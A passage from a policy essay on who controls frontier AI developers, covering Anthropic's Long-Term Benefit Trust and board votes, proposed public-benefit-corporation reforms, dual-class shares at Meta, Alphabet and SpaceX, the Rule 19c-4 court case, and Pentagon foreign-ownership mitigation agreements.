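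Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the co-founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Some shareholders gave up the right to elect their own director. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that in October the holders of voting preferred stock still elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created a seat for its investors in 2023 so that the board would always hear from them directly. After the listing, the general vote elects all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the founders have a majority of that vote.

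Class N shares keep the largest outside investors from voting on most questions. Zinner reported from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Seven technology companies invested another $26 billion alongside the listing, and all received Class N shares. But these shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

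### How the trust chooses directors

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now elect four of seven. Its Class T share has no expiry date and is not diluted when Anthropic sells more stock.

A single resignation can end that majority. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, leaving the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and loops found the seat still empty on October 7. The charter then let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For about five months, he and the two other directors whom the trust had not chosen could therefore have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees could have restored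 their majority by filling the seat.

According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also requires someone else's approval. Whoever controls that approval has a lot of power, because without that seat the trust elects only three of the seven directors. The prospectus describes the trust as "generally" able to elect and remove its directors. If the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Class E matters more than the phrase "limited matters" suggests.

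Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only original trustee left. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The other current trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus.

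LTBT trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, which would exclude her, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the LTBT's majority, so the trust's power over the board allows her to serve on the committee.

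### A dispute over a release

Suppose management wants to release a model, but two directors on the board's safety and risk committee want two more months of testing. Management might not have to ask the full board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. The board could insist on deciding, but only if enough directors knew about the release in time and were willing to intervene.

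If all four directors elected by the trust want the delay, they win by four votes to three. If one of them sides with management, the board approves the release by the same margin, and the trustees can't reverse the decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise the directors or replace the trust-elected director who sided with management.

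The founders could not stop the removal in a general vote, because the Class F share gives them no vote on the trust's directors. But if the seat is the one that needs extra approval, the trustees might remove the old director and then be unable to appoint a new one. The board would then be split three to three. If the earlier tie-breaking rule still applied after the listing, the chief executive would decide, and the trustees would have used their strongest power without stopping the release.

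Even a replacement who took office within a few weeks might arrive after the release. The new majority could withdraw the model, but customers would already have used it. If the dispute were about a model used inside the company, the trustees might never hear of it. Anthropic must warn them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a founder's private use of a model inside the company may not involve a transfer.

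The founders might respond by trying to reduce the trust's powers. The trust's directors could refuse to propose an ordinary charter amendment, and the trust could veto one that harmed its special rights. But in 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions in the original design that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without its consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power. The company wanted a way to correct a bad design because frontier governance was new.

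If Mowshowitz is right about the 2026 version, employees could decide a serious fight between the founders and the trustees. They would have formal votes, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Many would probably trust the founders more than a trustee they had never met, but they might side with the trustees, particularly if they had seen the test results themselves.

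The trustees would get little help from the PBC statute. The LTBT owns one share, which has no claim on profits and no market price. On a plain reading of section 367, that holding is far below both thresholds, so the trust could not sue on its own to enforce the balancing duty it exists to protect. It could presumably sue if someone denied it the right to elect directors.

### How well the design resists capture

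The structure is strongest against investors. The funds that bought a change to Tarn's charter needed other shareholders' votes, and at Anthropic no group of outside investors can outvote the founders if they vote together. A foreign state that secretly bought 15% of the company could not use those votes to choose a director either. According to KSL, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the Class F share lapses. This would slow a buyer who tried to replace all the general directors at once.

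Investors have other kinds of leverage, though. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Zinner noted that contracts give suppliers rights that their Class N shares do not, but that this is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Votes also offer no protection from a government that can cancel contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

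Dividing power between the founders and the trust makes it harder for either to capture the company. Tarn's founder could fill a whole committee after a single annual meeting, whereas Anthropic's founders choose fewer than half of the directors. The trustees can neither run the company nor profit from it. If the founders wanted the board to approve using a model for a private political campaign, they would have to persuade at least one director whom the trust can remove.

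Frazier called the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Nobody outside the trust approves new trustees, and a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within a year. The Federal Reserve's 14-year terms give much better protection to someone who wants to say something unpopular. A group that picks its own members also tends to pick people who think alike, and the public would have difficulty noticing.

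The trustees' expertise is another weakness. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees know a lot about public health, central banking, national security and physics. They may be good at spotting an executive who abuses power, which matters more for capture than technical skill does. But they would need expert help to judge whether a model's test results justified a delay.

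Outsiders couldn't fully check the arrangement before the listing, because two important documents were private. One is the trust agreement, which probably contains the rules for overriding or dissolving the trust. The other is a voting agreement that the trust appears to be party to, which loops warned might oblige the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. In response, loops called on Anthropic to publish both documents.

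On balance, the design protects well against an investor and reasonably well against one rogue founder. It is much weaker if the founders agree with one another and the staff support them. According to the filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone hostile to the mission got hold of the Class T share. But people outside the company would then be relying on the balancing duty, which they cannot enforce.

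### Repairs to the statute

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold up as an example to others. Legislators need not copy the trust and could instead amend the PBC statute or write a stricter version for frontier developers. They might consider four changes.

Lawmakers could let an attorney general enforce the balancing duty. A public official would not lose money if a risky release were delayed, and could demand documents that an ordinary stockholder would never see. The risk is political, as OpenAI's promise to stay in California showed on a small scale. An official could threaten to sue in order to get a favorable answer from a model or to punish a company for criticizing the government. Limiting the official to specific claims and requiring a judge's approval before any subpoena would reduce that risk.

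If members of the public could sue, enforcement would depend less on one politician. But Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so a broad rule would let almost anyone sue, including its competitors. A narrower rule could let only people with a concrete injury sue, and only for a court order. Under either rule, new plaintiffs would mostly lose as long as section 365 protects every informed decision that some sensible person might approve.

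An independent audit of the benefit report would be easier to introduce, since section 366 already lets companies choose outside certification. A law could require an annual audit and its publication. The auditor would need an outside standard, because judging a board against its own goals could reward a company for aiming low. The auditor would also need access to internal models and logs, which creates a security risk. It should not depend on the chief executive for its next contract. The expense would be small for a developer with Anthropic's revenue but could be heavy for a new competitor.

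A third repair would stop a company from dropping PBC status without consent. The simplest version would require a two-thirds vote. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1% of the votes in the Class F share, would also need about a third of the Class A votes, some of which they already own. Requiring a regulator's consent would be stricter, but it could trap a failing company in a form that kept investors away, and the regulator could demand something in return. Either rule would have to cover mergers, moves to another state and sales of the models. Otherwise a company could keep its PBC status and transfer everything valuable to an ordinary corporation. A Delaware rule would not have applied to xAI, which was a Nevada company.

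The most ambitious reform would require directors to put safety ahead of profit instead of balancing the two. OpenAI has accepted a version of this for safety and security decisions, and a statute could extend it to other developers. Directors could then no longer cite revenue to justify a release they knew carried a serious risk of mass casualties. But the law would have to define how serious a risk must be to trigger the duty, and judges would have to weigh technical evidence on which experts disagree. Developers bound by the duty might also fall behind competitors that are not, perhaps in other countries.

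A duty to prioritize safety could aid capture as well as prevent it. A founder could claim that only the founder's own team was careful enough to control a powerful model, and use the duty to resist a board that wanted to share control. The duty should therefore include a ban on using the company's models to gain political power or to escape the company's own oversight.

Section 365 already contains a more modest option. A charter can provide that failing to balance counts as disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal damages. Legislators could require that provision of frontier developers, but some good candidates would then refuse to serve, and those who accepted would want very expensive insurance.

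## Dual-class shares and the failed federal attempt to limit them

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote through one special share. Founders elsewhere usually get the same result with dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes per dollar invested than others. Bainbridge writes in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19c-4* that one vote per share was the American norm for over a century. That norm has weakened. Lichtenberg, using data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

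In 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule to defend the norm of one vote per share, but a federal court struck it down in 1990. The ruling still limits what a federal agency can require of an AI developer without authorization from Congress.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the shares has *kf* votes for every 1 − *f* that the others have. A majority requires *kf* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the most common ratio, the founder needs just over 9.1% of the stock. With 20 votes the threshold is 4.8%, and with four it is 20%.

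Tarn's founder had 40% of the votes and needed some of the other shareholders to skip the annual meeting. With ten-vote shares, a founder who owned 10% of the company could outvote all the other shareholders combined. Such a founder would also bear only a tenth of any loss in the company's value. If using a model for a private political campaign cost the company $10 billion, the founder would lose $1 billion and the other shareholders $9 billion.

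Founders or other insiders control three large AI developers in this way: Meta, Alphabet, and SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. The figures below come from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which projected Elon Musk's position after the company's stock market listing.

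| Company | Who holds the ten-vote shares | Their share of all stock | Their share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, almost entirely | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Alphabet | Insiders, mainly Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, mostly | 46.4% | 82.4% |

Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and keep his majority, provided the shares he sold lost their extra votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google, a founder needs an even smaller stake for a majority than the formula gives, because 45% of the stock has no votes. If a fraction *n* of the shares is non-voting, the founder needs only (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of all shares, which at Alphabet is about 5%. Page and Brin together have about 52% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal to phase out unequal voting.

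Musk's percentage of the stock includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which carry about a fifth of all the votes. He can already vote them, although he has not yet met the conditions for keeping them. He would control the board even without a majority of the total vote, because holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors for as long as any such share exists. Only those holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so he can't be fired unless he votes for it, as investors complained in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). If the other Class B holders kept their shares, Musk could reduce his stake to less than 4% of the company and still choose most of the board.

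Outside shareholders can object to a dual-class structure, but they can't change it. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to end the structure won 26.5% of the vote. The blogger corpgov calculates in *Meta AGM Results* that it would have won 85.2% without Zuckerberg's shares.

### Rule 19c-4 and the Business Roundtable case

General Motors set off the dispute in 1984 by announcing a second class of stock with half a vote per share. The New York Stock Exchange had long required one vote per share, but it was reluctant to enforce the rule against one of its most important companies. Two years later the exchange asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, for permission to relax the one-vote rule, but the SEC wrote its own rule instead.

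Rule 19c-4, adopted in July 1988, barred exchanges from listing the stock of any company that took away or reduced its existing shareholders' votes per share, even if the shareholders had approved the change in a one-share, one-vote ballot.

The SEC did not trust such approval because of a collective action problem. Suppose a founder with 20% of a company offers the other shareholders a slightly higher dividend if they swap their shares for new ones with a tenth of a vote. Someone with 100 shares knows that their votes will never decide anything, so swapping seems to give up nothing of value. If most shareholders reason this way, they lose the power to replace management, which may be worth far more to them than the dividend.

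Rule 19c-4 protected people who already owned voting shares, but it generally allowed a company to sell low-vote shares in its initial public offering. Google, Meta and SpaceX all had two classes of stock when they went public, so the rule would not have stopped them.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in June 1990. Judge Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, considered whether Congress had given the SEC power over how companies divide votes among their shareholders. He did not dispute the SEC's account of the collective action problem or decide whether the rule was wise.

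The SEC relied on a clause that let it amend exchange rules to further the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It argued that fair shareholder voting was one of those purposes, since the act regulates how companies ask absent shareholders for their votes. Williams replied that almost any rule can be said to serve a purpose stated broadly enough, so the court had to look at the means Congress had chosen, which in this part of the act was mainly disclosure. Congress wanted shareholders to be well informed when they voted but had not tried to control what they chose, whereas Rule 19c-4 prohibited a choice even after full disclosure and a fair vote.

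The court also worried about where the SEC's power would end. If fair voting justified this rule, it could also justify federal rules on independent directors, audit committees and shareholder approval of mergers. The SEC could then create a national corporate law by controlling access to the stock market, although states had traditionally governed these matters. The SEC's lawyers could offer no limit except the special history of the New York exchange's rule. Williams wrote that the SEC "must turn to Congress" if it thought that shareholder voting did not work.

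An official at a firm that advises institutional investors called the court's decision to allow unequal voting rights "a dark day in corporate governance" (Los Angeles Times, *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock*, 1990).

The decision restricts agencies but leaves Congress free to act. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress ordered the SEC to make exchanges require independent audit committees, one of the subjects that had worried the court. Congress could similarly require exchanges to refuse to list a frontier developer unless it had a safety committee or limited its founder's votes. An agency that tried this without a new statute would probably lose in court. The 1990 court ruled against the SEC even though it assumed that it owed the agency's reading of the law some deference, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. A listing rule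 would also not apply to a developer that stayed private.

### The exchange rules that took its place

The exchanges later adopted much of Rule 19c-4 voluntarily. In 1994, encouraged by SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, the main US exchanges agreed on a common policy that bars listed companies from disparately reducing the voting rights of existing shareholders. The policy has the same gap as the old rule, because a company may still choose almost any voting structure before it lists.

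A merger is another way around the protection. Rule 19c-4 presumed that a company could issue low-vote shares to carry out a genuine merger. Tesla, Musk's car company, has one class of stock, but in October 2026 its board and SpaceX's formed special committees to explore combining the companies (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). They could agree on a deal by the end of the year, but holders of half of all Tesla's shares would have to approve it (Pritchard, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*). Musk could end up with 56% of the votes in the combined company, according to an estimate in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026). Tesla's shareholders could therefore block the merger, but if they approved it, Musk could outvote them on almost everything afterwards.

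Exchanges also relax board independence rules when one person controls the vote, so founder control can weaken the board as well as the shareholders. SpaceX planned to use the same Nasdaq exemption that lets a founder sit on Anthropic's nominating committee. The exemption also removes the requirements for a majority of independent directors and a fully independent pay committee.

### What happens to dual-class companies

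Most research on dual-class shares is about whether they are good for investors. The best-known American study is *Extreme Governance* (2010), in which Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick listed every US dual-class company they could find from 1995 to 2002, about 6% of public companies. Insiders at these companies had, on average, roughly 60% of the votes and a claim on 40% of the profits.

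These companies separated votes from profits, so the three economists could estimate how each affected a company's market value relative to its assets. Value rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. That fits the example of the $10 billion campaign, since a founder who owns more of the stock bears more of the loss. But founders choose their share structures, so companies with different structures might also have differed in other ways. The economists repeated the analysis using facts that predicted a dual-class structure but should not have affected later value directly, such as whether the company bore a person's name when it went public. The estimates were about the same size but less statistically certain.

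*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared US dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but the premium faded and turned into a discount after roughly six to nine years. One plausible explanation is that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, while being unable to replace the founder does more harm as the company ages.

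Ritter's figures fit the early part of that pattern. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so these figures don't prove that the votes cause success.

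These studies are a poor guide to capture. A company might become more valuable by selling surveillance tools in breach of its own charter, and a founder who delayed a dangerous model might lower the company's value. The research gives investors a reason to want founder control to expire, but legislators can't use it to judge whether expiry would make an AI developer safer.

### Ways to limit a founder's votes

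A time-based sunset gives every share one vote after a fixed period. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants exchanges to require this within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes for an extension. It has also drafted a federal bill to that effect. Under such a rule, extra votes would have expired at Google in 2011 and at Meta in 2019 unless outside shareholders had agreed to keep them. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council urged SpaceX to accept the same limit because the company's dual-class plan had no end date.

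Seven years is a long time in AI, though it may suit an ordinary technology company. xAI was three years old when SpaceX listed. A shorter period would leave less time for misuse but might persuade founders to keep their companies private.

An event-based sunset ends the extra votes when the founder dies, leaves the company or sells most of the stock. This stops control from outlasting the person investors chose to trust, but it does nothing about a founder who stays and abuses the position. SpaceX's version does little to prevent even inherited control. Its Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's heirs could control xAI without having worked there.

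Capping the number of votes per share forces a founder to own more of the company to keep control. A limit of four votes per share would leave Zuckerberg with about 38% of Meta's votes, so he would need allies to win a contested vote. The same limit would still leave Musk with a large majority at SpaceX because he owns so much of the company. Founders could also easily evade the cap if they were allowed a separate right to elect directors, as SpaceX's Class B holders are.

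Another approach leaves the founder in charge of ordinary business but gives every share one vote on certain matters. Hong Kong did this when it admitted dual-class companies in 2018, requiring one vote per share on changes to the company's constitution and on the choice of independent directors. Its rules also capped founders' shares at ten votes each and required founders to own at least 10% of the company at listing. With ten votes per share, a founder who owned the minimum 10% still had a majority on everything else.

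Other financial centers have loosened their rules as they compete for listings. In 2021 London's main market began to allow up to 20 votes per share for five years, mainly so that founders could keep their board seats and resist takeovers. In 2024 it removed the vote cap and the time limit for founders, but institutional investors face a ten-year limit. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to allow multiple-vote shares by December 5, 2026 at companies that list on certain markets designed largely for smaller firms. States must either cap the ratio of votes between share classes or restrict the extra votes on major decisions. If only one country imposed strict limits, AI developers might list elsewhere.

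### How Delaware, Texas and Nevada compete for founders

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sue, but this protection has weakened too. Delaware's courts used to require a controlling shareholder to prove that the price and process of any deal with the company were fair, unless both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved the deal.

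In January 2024 a Delaware judge canceled Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, after finding that he had controlled the process. Musk urged companies to leave the state. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas the next month, and Tesla followed that June. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025, but by then legislators had changed the law to discourage more departures.

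The new law, Senate Bill 21, took effect in March 2025. For most deals with a controller, approval by either the committee or the other shareholders is now enough, but a deal that takes the company private still needs both. The committee must have at least two directors whom the board has judged disinterested, and they must act in good faith and without gross negligence.

If Tarn's founder wanted to license an unreleased model at a low price to a political consulting firm that the founder owned, two directors could protect the deal from challenge. The founder may have picked both directors, so getting their support may not be much of an obstacle. The law also limits which company records shareholders can see, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, but a founder's secret use of a model is more likely to appear in messages and computing logs.

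A shareholder challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, arguing that it unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's power to provide a fair remedy and wrongly applied to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2026.

Texas offers controllers even more protection. Its 2025 law lets a public company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before suing on the company's behalf. SpaceX proposed to adopt the full 3%, according to the Council of Institutional Investors. At the expected listing price of $135 a share, that stake would cost about $53 billion, whereas a stockholder in a listed Delaware PBC needs $2 million worth of shares. SpaceX's bylaws would also send disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and bar shareholders from suing as a group. Its charter would let Musk compete with the company, which would remove part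 of the duty of loyalty that might otherwise stop him from taking an AI project elsewhere.

Nevada generally makes directors pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Dropbox, whose founder controls it through extra votes, reincorporated there in 2025. A controller can often approve such a move alone. When TripAdvisor shareholders objected that its move to Nevada would protect the controller from lawsuits, Delaware's supreme court held in February 2025 that the deferential business judgment rule applied to the decision.

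A founder could therefore escape a check that exists only in Delaware's corporate law by voting to reincorporate in another state. Legislators could instead impose the check on any company that trains or sells frontier models, wherever it is incorporated, though the Constitution limits what one state may demand of another state's companies.

### Would investors be more careful than founders?

Taking votes from a founder gives more power to investors, who may care less about safety. Most large shareholders are funds with a duty to earn returns for their clients. If a founder wanted to spend six months testing a dangerous model and the funds wanted the revenue, one vote per share could make the company more reckless. Founders often defend their control in similar terms. According to Webull, Musk told The Economist that he needed control to focus on the next five to ten years. Meta's board gives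 the same long-term justification.

The votes at Meta in May 2026 offer some support for this objection. By corpgov's calculation, the same outside shareholders who overwhelmingly opposed dual-class stock gave only 32.9% support to a proposal on oversight of AI data use and 21.3% to one on data protection and generative AI chatbots. These proposals had little to do with catastrophic risks, and some investors may have disliked the wording or thought Meta was already doing enough. Still, the results suggest that investors care more about their own voting power than about supervising AI.

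But Zuckerberg also voted his shares against both proposals, so founder control did not produce more oversight either. Extra votes give a reckless founder as much power as a careful one, and nobody can remove a careful founder who becomes reckless. Investors at least disagree with one another and can sell their shares, and a covert project would be harder to hide if its leader needed the support of many unrelated funds.

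Legislators could let a founder keep ten votes per share on ordinary business but require separate majorities of the founder's class and the outside shareholders for any proposal to weaken a safety committee, remove its members or move the company to another state. The founder could then block investors who wanted to abolish the committee to increase profits, and the investors could block a founder who wanted to escape its supervision.

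This would fail if both sides wanted the same thing, which is quite likely when a committee is delaying a very profitable model. Someone who owns no shares in the company, such as a regulator or a trust, would then need to protect the committee. Until that protection exists, a mandatory sunset on an AI developer's dual-class shares could transfer control from a founder who might care about safety to shareholders who have no duty to care about it.

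## Defense contractors under foreign ownership

The US government already restrains the foreign owners of some defense contractors by requiring directors who have no tie to the contractor or its owner. A contractor needs a security clearance to work with classified information. A foreign company that buys a contractor could replace its directors and chief executive, and then ask to see the designs for a missile.

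The rules let foreign owners keep their investment but limit what they can do with their votes. Refusing clearances to all foreign-owned companies would be simpler, but the Pentagon would lose suppliers such as the US business of Britain's BAE Systems.

### What counts as foreign influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has power over its management or operations that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm its work on a classified contract (32 CFR Part 117). The ability to influence the choice of one director can be enough, even if the foreign interest owns only a minority of the shares and has never used that power.

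Officials weigh eight factors together. They look for any record of espionage against US targets, penalties for transferring technology without permission, and failures to comply with US laws and contracts. They also consider how sensitive the information is, how large the foreign interest is and where it comes from, whether a foreign government owns or controls any of the company, what security agreements the United States has with the foreign country involved, and anything else that could give a foreign interest influence.

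Officials trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, so the state that bought 15% of Tarn through a chain of funds would be a clear case of foreign influence. Influence can also come from a loan or a large customer, and the remedy may then be to repay the debt or find other income. But the rules would apply to Tarn only if it held or wanted a clearance.

A contractor discloses its foreign ties on a standard form and must report significant changes, including the start of talks about a sale to a foreign buyer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then decides what protection the company needs. The agency covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts. A separate federal committee reviews the foreign purchase.

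### From a board resolution to a voting trust

DCSA has five main instruments for dealing with foreign ownership. The comparison below, from lightest to heaviest, follows DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Who sits on the board | What the owner can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | The existing directors | Votes its shares as before |
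| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a right to a board seat | The owner's representative, at least one outside director, and others | Votes its shares and has a voice in ordinary business |
| Special security agreement | Effective control | Three outside directors, one or two company officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | Most ordinary business, but without a board majority |
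| Proxy agreement | Effective control | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Major asset sales, pledges of stock or assets, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy |
| Voting trust | Effective control | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The same matters as under a proxy agreement |

A board resolution is little more than a promise by the directors. They name the foreign shareholder, state how many shares it owns and certify that it will not get access to classified information, and they confirm this every year. DCSA gives the example of a British investor who owns 10% of the voting stock and can't appoint a director.

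Under the two kinds of security agreement, the owner's representatives are called inside directors. They can discuss and vote on ordinary business but can't see classified material. The outside directors who balance them must be US citizens living in the United States, hold a clearance, and have no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA must approve each outside director.

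Before a company under a special security agreement can access the most sensitive material, such as top secret documents or nuclear weapons data, DCSA may have to find that the access is consistent with national security. For some categories of material, another agency must also agree, and eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* gives that agency 30 days to respond.

A proxy agreement removes this restriction because the owner gives up almost all its power. Three US citizens, again approved by DCSA, vote the owner's shares, sit on the board and choose the other directors. A voting trust works the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares. The owner still receives the profits and can block a few decisions, such as a merger, that could destroy its investment. Foreign owners therefore have to give up influence over the company if they want it to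 do more classified work.

Anthropic's trust loosely resembles these arrangements, since its trustees also elect directors though they have no claim on the company's profits. But Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, whereas a federal agency must approve every proxy holder.

### How an agreement works inside a company

BETA Technologies, a Vermont company that makes electric aircraft, published its *Security Control Agreement* (2025) when it prepared to list its shares. A unit of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owned less than 4% of the company, but the Pentagon would not grant or continue a security clearance without the agreement.

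The agreement requires outside directors, and officers who sit on the board, to act first in the US national interest and to serve the company and its shareholders only where doing so is consistent with that interest. OpenAI's directors have a similar ranking of duties on safety and security, but most directors of Delaware companies do not.

BETA's shareholders can't easily remove an outside director. They must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice, and the removal takes effect only after DCSA has said in writing that it does not object and has approved a successor. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee lack this protection. However, BETA's shareholders can remove an outside director at once if they consider it necessary to prevent a violation of law or damage to the company, as long as they tell DCSA by the time they do it. A hostile owner could abuse the phrase "damage to the Company",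 though DCSA would know about the removal immediately.

The outside directors and any board members who are officers with clearances form a Government Security Committee, which an outside director chairs. The company's facility security officer runs security day to day and advises the committee. Management can't remove the security officer without the chair's consent, which gives an employee who reports a problem to the committee some protection from the chief executive.

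The committee oversees several plans:

- The technology control plan keeps people away from information they are not authorized to see. Under Part 117, its measures can include special badges, escorts and separate work areas.
- The electronic communications plan covers email, telephone calls, video meetings and messaging between the company and the foreign owner. It includes a diagram of which networks they share and must also guard against the owner using messages to influence classified work.
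- The affiliated operations plan covers business dealings between the two. The committee votes on each commercial contract with the owner's companies, and DCSA must approve any sharing of employees.

Meetings between BETA's staff and the Qatari investor also need approval, wherever they take place. An outside director must approve most of them in advance, while the security officer can clear routine commercial ones. Even a purely social meeting requires a written report afterwards. The company keeps a record of every request, and DCSA can inspect it.

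These limits apply to the investor and its affiliates, but the agreement's definition of an affiliate excludes the government of Qatar. Although the sovereign wealth fund must formally accept the ban on access to secrets, the visit rules apparently would not cover a Qatari minister who wanted to talk to BETA's engineers. Other laws on secrets and exports would still apply.

DCSA meets the committee and senior executives once a year, and the company must submit a report describing any violations, including accidental ones. If BETA commits a serious breach, the government can cancel its classified contracts, revoke its clearance or bar it from all federal contracts. It can also give the contracts to a competitor and make BETA pay for the transfer. A milder option is to suspend visits. Lying to the government about compliance can be a crime.

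BAE Systems, Inc., the US business of Britain's BAE Systems, shows who tends to serve on such boards. It operates under a special security agreement, and its outside directors and other US-based directors make up its Government Security Committee (BAE Systems' *United States Suppliers*). The board's chair, Jonathan Greenert, is a former head of the US Navy (BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*). BAE Systems (2021) announced that Gina Haspel, a former CIA director, and Stephen Wilson, a former vice chief of staff of the Air Force, had joined the board. BAE Systems (2024) later announced the addition of a former head of the agency that runs US spy satellites.

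People with these careers know how secrets leak and would be embarrassed to have missed a leak on their own board, so they have good reason to resist a British executive who asks for something improper. It is less clear that they are suited to resisting the Pentagon, where several of them spent their working lives.

### What government audits have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed these arrangements repeatedly. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990) reported that defense officials knew of no secrets lost under special security agreements, but that most current and former officials thought the policy was inadequate. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) reported that 54 foreign-owned contractors were working under the heavier arrangements. The agreements at most of the 14 companies GAO examined left some risk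 of foreign control or influence.

The most detailed evidence of failure comes from GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005), which examined 27 case files. DCSA's predecessor relied on contractors to report their own foreign ties, and some did so months late. One contractor hired a foreign president, and the agency found out nine months later from the company's website. At another, a foreign citizen sat on the board for 15 months before the auditors noticed. A third appeared to have access to classified information for at least six months after a foreign company bought it, with no protective measure in place.

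The sanction was also weaker in practice than on paper. The rules in 2005 required the agency to suspend a contractor's clearance until it had dealt with the foreign influence, but some field offices rarely did so if the contractor was cooperating. The rules now generally allow a contractor to keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, provided there is no sign that secrets are at risk.

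The Pentagon rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations in 2005 and partly accepted the other. According to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), the agency later improved how it identified contractors with possible foreign influence but still reported a shortage of resources.

That shortage has continued. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that in 2023 DCSA had the resources for only 25 to 30% of its required oversight. DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 but oversees more than 12,500 facilities. At that rate, reviewing every facility once would take more than two and a half years, whereas Pentagon guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA tries to prioritize risky sites, and its main concerns include foreign-influenced facilities that have gone 18 months without a review. Its officials have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities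 for every year that a review is late.

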